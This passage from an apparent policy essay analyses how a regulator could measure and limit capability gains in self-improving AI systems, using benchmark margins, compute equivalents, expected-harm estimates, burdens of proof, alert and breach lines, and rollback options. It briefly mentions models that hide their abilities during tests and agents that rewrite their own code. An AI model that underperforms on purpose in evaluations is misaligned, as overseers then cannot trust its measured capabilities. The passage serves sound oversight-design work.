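| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June to October 2024 | 4.3 | 3.7 | Exceeded |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April to August 2026 | 5.9 | 5.1 | Exceeded |

The margin separates small refreshes from large ones, but less reliably than the table suggests. The 90% intervals for recent models extend roughly 2 to 3 points either side of the score, so the margin is about as large as the error in a single model's score. Time horizons are less precise, and METR's interval for one strong model spanned more than a factor of four. A tester who ran both versions on the same tasks would measure the gain more precisely than either published scale allows.

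The exchange rate between points and months also depends on the trend used. Models that don't reason at length improved by 6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was such a model, and at that rate its gain was worth 8.6 months instead of 3.7. A limit of 2.5 months would allow 1.3 points at the slower pace and 2.9 at the faster one. A limit set in months therefore allows larger gains when the field speeds up, which is when a regulator has most reason to worry. Fixing the exchange rate at approval avoids this.

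A general index can also miss a gain in a dangerous skill, as the comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra showed for a similar mix of tests. A tester needs a separate trend for each dangerous skill, but few such trends exist.

### Equivalent compute

The same gain can be expressed as the extra training compute that would have produced it, as Davidson and colleagues did for tools and prompts. The tester takes several models that differ mainly in training compute and measures how their scores rise. If ten times the compute adds 12 points,

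compute multiple = 10^(gain ÷ 12)

If ten times the compute adds 12 points on a benchmark, a gain of 5 points is equivalent to 2.6 times the compute, and a fourfold limit allows a gain of 7.2 points. On a benchmark where ten times the compute adds only 6 points, the same limit allows a gain of 3.6 points.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied its fourfold trigger only to scores on automated tests. Accumulated fine-tuning and other enhancements matter most in a system that learns in use, but the policy counted them in calendar time because the company had no metric for their effect.

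The conversion depends on a stable relationship between training compute and capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this relationship weakens when companies improve models by other means, such as longer reasoning. An output-based measure then remains more useful than a legal threshold that counts operations, because it still measures what the system can do. But "four times the compute" means little if extra compute in the original training no longer produces the gains that the tester is trying to measure.

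### Expected harm

A regulator ultimately cares about harm, so the most direct line would limit how much harm a gain adds. For cyberattacks, a simple version is

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals use an assistant in 1,000 attacks a year and each successful attack costs $4 million. If 0.5% of attacks succeed with the reference copy and 0.8% with the adapted system, expected harm rises from $20 million to $32 million a year. That increase would exceed a limit of $10 million, but no affordable benchmark could detect a gain of 0.3 percentage points.

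This approach accounts for things a score leaves out, including the number of users and the strength of the safeguards. But its inputs are mostly guesses. The increase is $120 million if the real number of attacks is 10,000, and $1.2 million if it is 100. Even nuclear engineers, who have detailed models of how reactors fail, can't put a number on every risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in *RG 1.174*, its guide to changes at licensed plants, that the size of unanalysed risks is "difficult (if not impossible)" to determine.

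If breaches were judged by expected harm, a company could also offset a capability gain by adding safeguards. That is sensible if the aim is to limit harm, but it would let a self-improving system keep gaining capability under a rule meant to stop it. Expected harm is more useful for choosing where to put a fixed level, or how tight to make a margin, than for deciding whether a particular gain is a breach.

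### Judging growth or level

Three invented systems show how the choice of threshold changes whether a gain counts as a breach. The danger level is a score of 60%, and a tenfold increase in compute again adds 12 points.

| Reference copy → adapted system | Margin of 5 points | Level of 60% | Limit of 4 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 13% | Breach | No breach | Breach (4.6 times) |
| 42% → 52% | Breach | No breach | Breach (6.8 times) |
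| 57% → 61% | No breach | Breach | No breach (2.2 times) |

The first system still fails almost everything, while the third made the smallest gain and has become dangerous. This is an argument for judging a system by its level of capability, because harm depends on what it can do rather than on how much it has improved. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gain of 5.9 index points is large, but its August 2026 score was about where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had already been in December 2025. Its improvement therefore added little general ability that wasn't already available.

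The argument for judging an adapted model by its growth is that evaluators don't know at what level a capability becomes dangerous. A fixed limit therefore rests on a guess, whereas the reference copy is a system they have examined and accepted. The more the adapted model gains over that copy, the less the evidence for its approval applies, and its safeguards may no longer match its abilities. A gain can also be a warning when the capability is still low, since a gain that took three weeks may be followed by another in the next three.

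Supporters of a ban on self-improvement can add that they want to prohibit growth itself. If each improvement speeds up the next, waiting for a dangerous level could mean acting too late. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is a full generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example and warns that its oversight practices might not keep up with that pace. On Epoch's index, o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1. Repeating that gain every four weeks would add 57 points a year, about four times the recent pace of the frontier.

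That reply justifies watching growth, but a delta is still an imperfect test of self-improvement because it doesn't show who caused the gain. An assistant can gain 8 points because a company retrained it on better data, without improving itself in any worrying sense. An agent can also rewrite its own code for weeks and gain nothing, as some of the Gomoku experiments showed. The delta can show whether changes to a system have produced enough growth to matter, but a regulator who wants to ban self-improvement also needs records of what changed the system.

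The NRC considers an increase in risk together with the overall level of risk. Its main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's core suffers severe damage.

| Increase from a proposed change, per reactor per year | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC considers it whatever the total risk, but if the total seems well above 1 in 10,000, the focus should be on reducing it |
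| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC does not normally consider it |

An earlier draft was stricter. As the NRC (1997) described it, plants whose total risk already exceeded the guideline could have proposed only changes that did not increase that risk.

A capability rule could copy this by shrinking the margin as the reference copy gets closer to the danger level. For example, the margin could be a quarter of the remaining distance, up to a maximum of 10 points. If the danger level is 60%, a reference copy at 12% gets a margin of 10 points, one at 42% gets 4.5, and one at 54% gets 1.5. This also limits how much small gains can add up across recertifications. If a system starting at 42% used its whole margin before each of ten recertifications, its distance from the danger level would shrink from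 18 points to 1, but it would never reach 60%.

However, the margin becomes smallest where precise measurement is hardest. If results differ on 20% of tasks, a tester would need about 3,400 paired tasks to show that a gain is below 1.5 points, even if the measured gain were zero. The formula also depends on a danger level, so a bad guess at that level distorts every margin.

### Who has to prove what

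Suppose a test finds a gain of 3 points, plus or minus 4, and the margin is 5. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from -1 to 7 points. This result counts as a breach if the company must prove that the gain is below 5, but not if the regulator must prove that it is above 5.

| Measured gain, plus or minus 4 | Proof of excess required | Proof of compliance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (−4 to 4) | No breach | No breach |
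| 3 (−1 to 7) | No breach | Breach |
| 8 (4 to 12) | No breach | Breach |
| 10 (6 to 14) | Breach | Breach |

With an error of plus or minus 4 points, which takes about 480 paired tasks, the burden of proof decides the verdict for any measured gain between 1 and 9 points. An unchanged system would fail the compliance rule about 31% of the time, and a system that had gained 10 points, twice the margin, would pass the excess rule equally often. Four times as many tasks would halve the error and cut both rates to well under 1%. The company has a reason to pay for those extra tasks if it carries the burden, but it benefits from the noise if the regulator does.

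Developers' policies have tended to put the burden of proof on the developer. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to treating a model as having passed a threshold if testing could not show that it was sufficiently far below. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, then unreleased, though it did not claim to have shown that the model had reached that level. For models that may hide their abilities in tests, OpenAI's framework suggests either elicitation that overcomes the hiding or a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. In the EU's Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues similarly invoke the precautionary principle for risks that existing data can't fully assess.

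These policies mostly require safeguards or further testing, and a company can bear doing either unnecessarily. Taking an approved product off the market with a 31% chance of error is harder to defend. The burden of proof should therefore depend on the consequences of the finding.

### An alert line and a breach line

A two-line rule does this by asking the company to prove compliance at the first line and the regulator to prove excess at the second. With a margin of 5, it could work as follows:

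1. The tester runs the routine test. If the whole interval lies below 5 points, the system passes.
2. If any of the interval lies above 5, the tester raises an alert. The company pauses learning, and the tester runs a fuller test with new tasks, stronger elicitation of both systems and the crossed comparison of old and new parts.
3. If the whole interval from the fuller test lies above 5, the tester declares a breach. If it lies below 5, learning resumes.
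4. If the result is still unclear at a deadline, a default fixed in advance applies.

A first result of 3 ± 4 points raises an alert. If the fuller test gives 2 ± 2, the company is cleared, and if it gives 8 ± 2, the company is in breach. A result of 4 ± 2 is inconclusive, and reducing the error to 1 point would take about 7,700 tasks, so the default for inconclusive results matters. For dangerous skills, the default could be a return to the last version that clearly passed. For routine skills, the company could keep using the current version, with learning still paused, until the next scheduled test.

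The alert line can also use a different, easier test. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic assumed that a model had not passed the thresholds for automated AI research if it could not do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. If a model reached that checkpoint, Anthropic would have started testing for the thresholds themselves. OpenAI similarly runs automated evaluations often and uses expert "deep dives" to check that they measure the right things.

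If the alert line is too low, testers spend too much of their time on alerts. Anthropic's first policy called for an evaluation every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. The company later moved to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, which quotes this explanation, describes the newer wording as weaker and favors a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An alert line should likewise leave time for proper tests, and a company shouldn't be able to postpone those tests.

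### What follows a breach

The regulator should fix the consequences before the first test, since a company with a popular product will argue for leniency afterwards. The main options do different things:

- **Pause.** The company stops weight updates and new memory, while users keep the current version. This prevents further growth but leaves the gain in place.
- **Rollback.** The company returns to the last version that clearly passed, or to the reference copy. This removes the gain along with useful changes such as security fixes, which the company may have to add again separately. The company also keeps the training data and could reproduce the gain.
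- **Recertification.** This is the only option that lets the company keep the gain for good, provided the adapted system passes.

The company could combine these responses by pausing at once, rolling back within a few days and applying for recertification if it wants the new capability. If the notes alone caused the gain, deleting them may be enough, although the tester should repeat the test to make sure. OpenAI's framework is more severe, and says OpenAI will halt further development if a model reaches a Critical level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

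The consequences of a breach also need to apply to systems still in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) pointed out that evidence about Astra's abilities had made stronger safeguards more urgent throughout training, not only at release. If a rollback applied only to the version customers use, a company could keep running the stronger system internally.

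### False alarms, misses and gains just below the line

Acting when nothing is wrong costs the company and its users money. Failing to act when the gain is real may cost far more, and some of the harm may be irreversible. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss and *p* the probability that the gain exceeds the margin, acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

With a measured gain of 3 ± 4, the chance that the true gain exceeds 5 is about 16%, if all gains were equally plausible beforehand. Acting is then worthwhile if a miss costs more than about five times as much as a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs $20 million, a two-week pause $1 million and the loss of an approval $100 million. The regulator should order the pause if the chance is above 5%, but withdraw the approval only if it is above 83%. These figures are invented and leave out deterrence, which is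 a reason to punish a proven breach more heavily, but they show why different consequences need different thresholds of evidence.

Any limit gives a company a reason to keep its gain just below it. This is not always a problem, because a company that keeps its true gain at 4.9 points has complied with a 5-point limit. It becomes a problem when the company exploits the error in the test. If the error is plus or minus 4 points and the rule requires proof that the gain exceeds the limit, a company that accepts a 5% risk of a breach finding could let its true gain reach about 5.6 points. If the error is plus or minus 2 points and the rule requires proof that the gain is within the limit, the same company would have to keep its true gain below about 1.3 points.

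The type of line also affects a company's incentives at the original approval. If the margin is a fixed number of points, the company wants the certified model to score as high as possible, because a higher reference score raises the line, and this encourages thorough elicitation. If the margin shrinks near a danger level, the company may prefer a low score, which gives it a wider margin. Independent evaluators should therefore do the elicitation under any rule whose margin depends on the reference score.

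Increasing scrutiny before companies reach the line can discourage them from aiming at it. The NRC reviews an application more intensively as the results approach a boundary, and it calls the boundaries "intentionally blurry" to keep its own discretion. Plants that approve their own changes don't get this flexibility and can't treat a guideline as met once they exceed it. A similar division would suit AI companies, with a sharp line when they judge themselves and some room for judgement when a regulator reviews the evidence. Too much discretion, however, would make it hard for companies to plan, because the line could change during the review.

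### One verdict from several benchmarks

The tester will have several deltas, and the method of combining them can change whether the tester finds a breach. The two adapted systems below are invented. The first has improved at programming, and the second at carrying out attacks.

| Benchmark | Better programmer | Better attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | +16 | +4 |
| Science questions | +6 | 0 |
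| Software exploits | +1 | +9 |
| Work with pathogens | +1 | −1 |
| **Any one above 5** | Breach | Breach |
| **Average above 5** | Breach (6.0) | No breach (3.0) |
| **Average weighted by danger, above 5** | No breach (3.0) | No breach (3.6) |
| **Separate margins (20, 10, 4 and 2)** | No breach | Breach |

The simple average misjudges both cases, flagging the programmer's useful gain and missing the attacker's dangerous one. Weighting coding and science at 10% each and the two dangerous skills at 40% each clears the programmer, but it also clears the attacker, because a loss in one dangerous skill offsets a gain in the other. Yet an assistant that has become worse at biology is no less useful for breaking into networks. The weights also require somebody to decide how many points of hacking skill equal one point of skill with pathogens, which takes the same guesses as estimating expected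 harm.

Counting an excessive gain on any single benchmark as a breach prevents this kind of offsetting. The NRC applies the same principle to reactors, where a proposed change has to meet separate guidelines for core damage and for large early releases of radioactivity. But if every benchmark has the same margin, the programming model is in breach for doing its approved job better. Setting each margin according to how dangerous the skill is gives the intended verdict in both cases. The tester still has to correct for the number of benchmarks.

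Averaging results across benchmarks helps detect a small, broad gain. If a system gains 3 points on each of four benchmarks and each delta has an error of plus or minus 4, no single gain can be distinguished from chance. If the errors are independent, the average gain is 3 ± 2, which is clear evidence of growth. A tester could therefore use separate margins to define a breach and the average of the general benchmarks to trigger an alert. An alert would lead to a fuller test of the dangerous skills to check for a breach.
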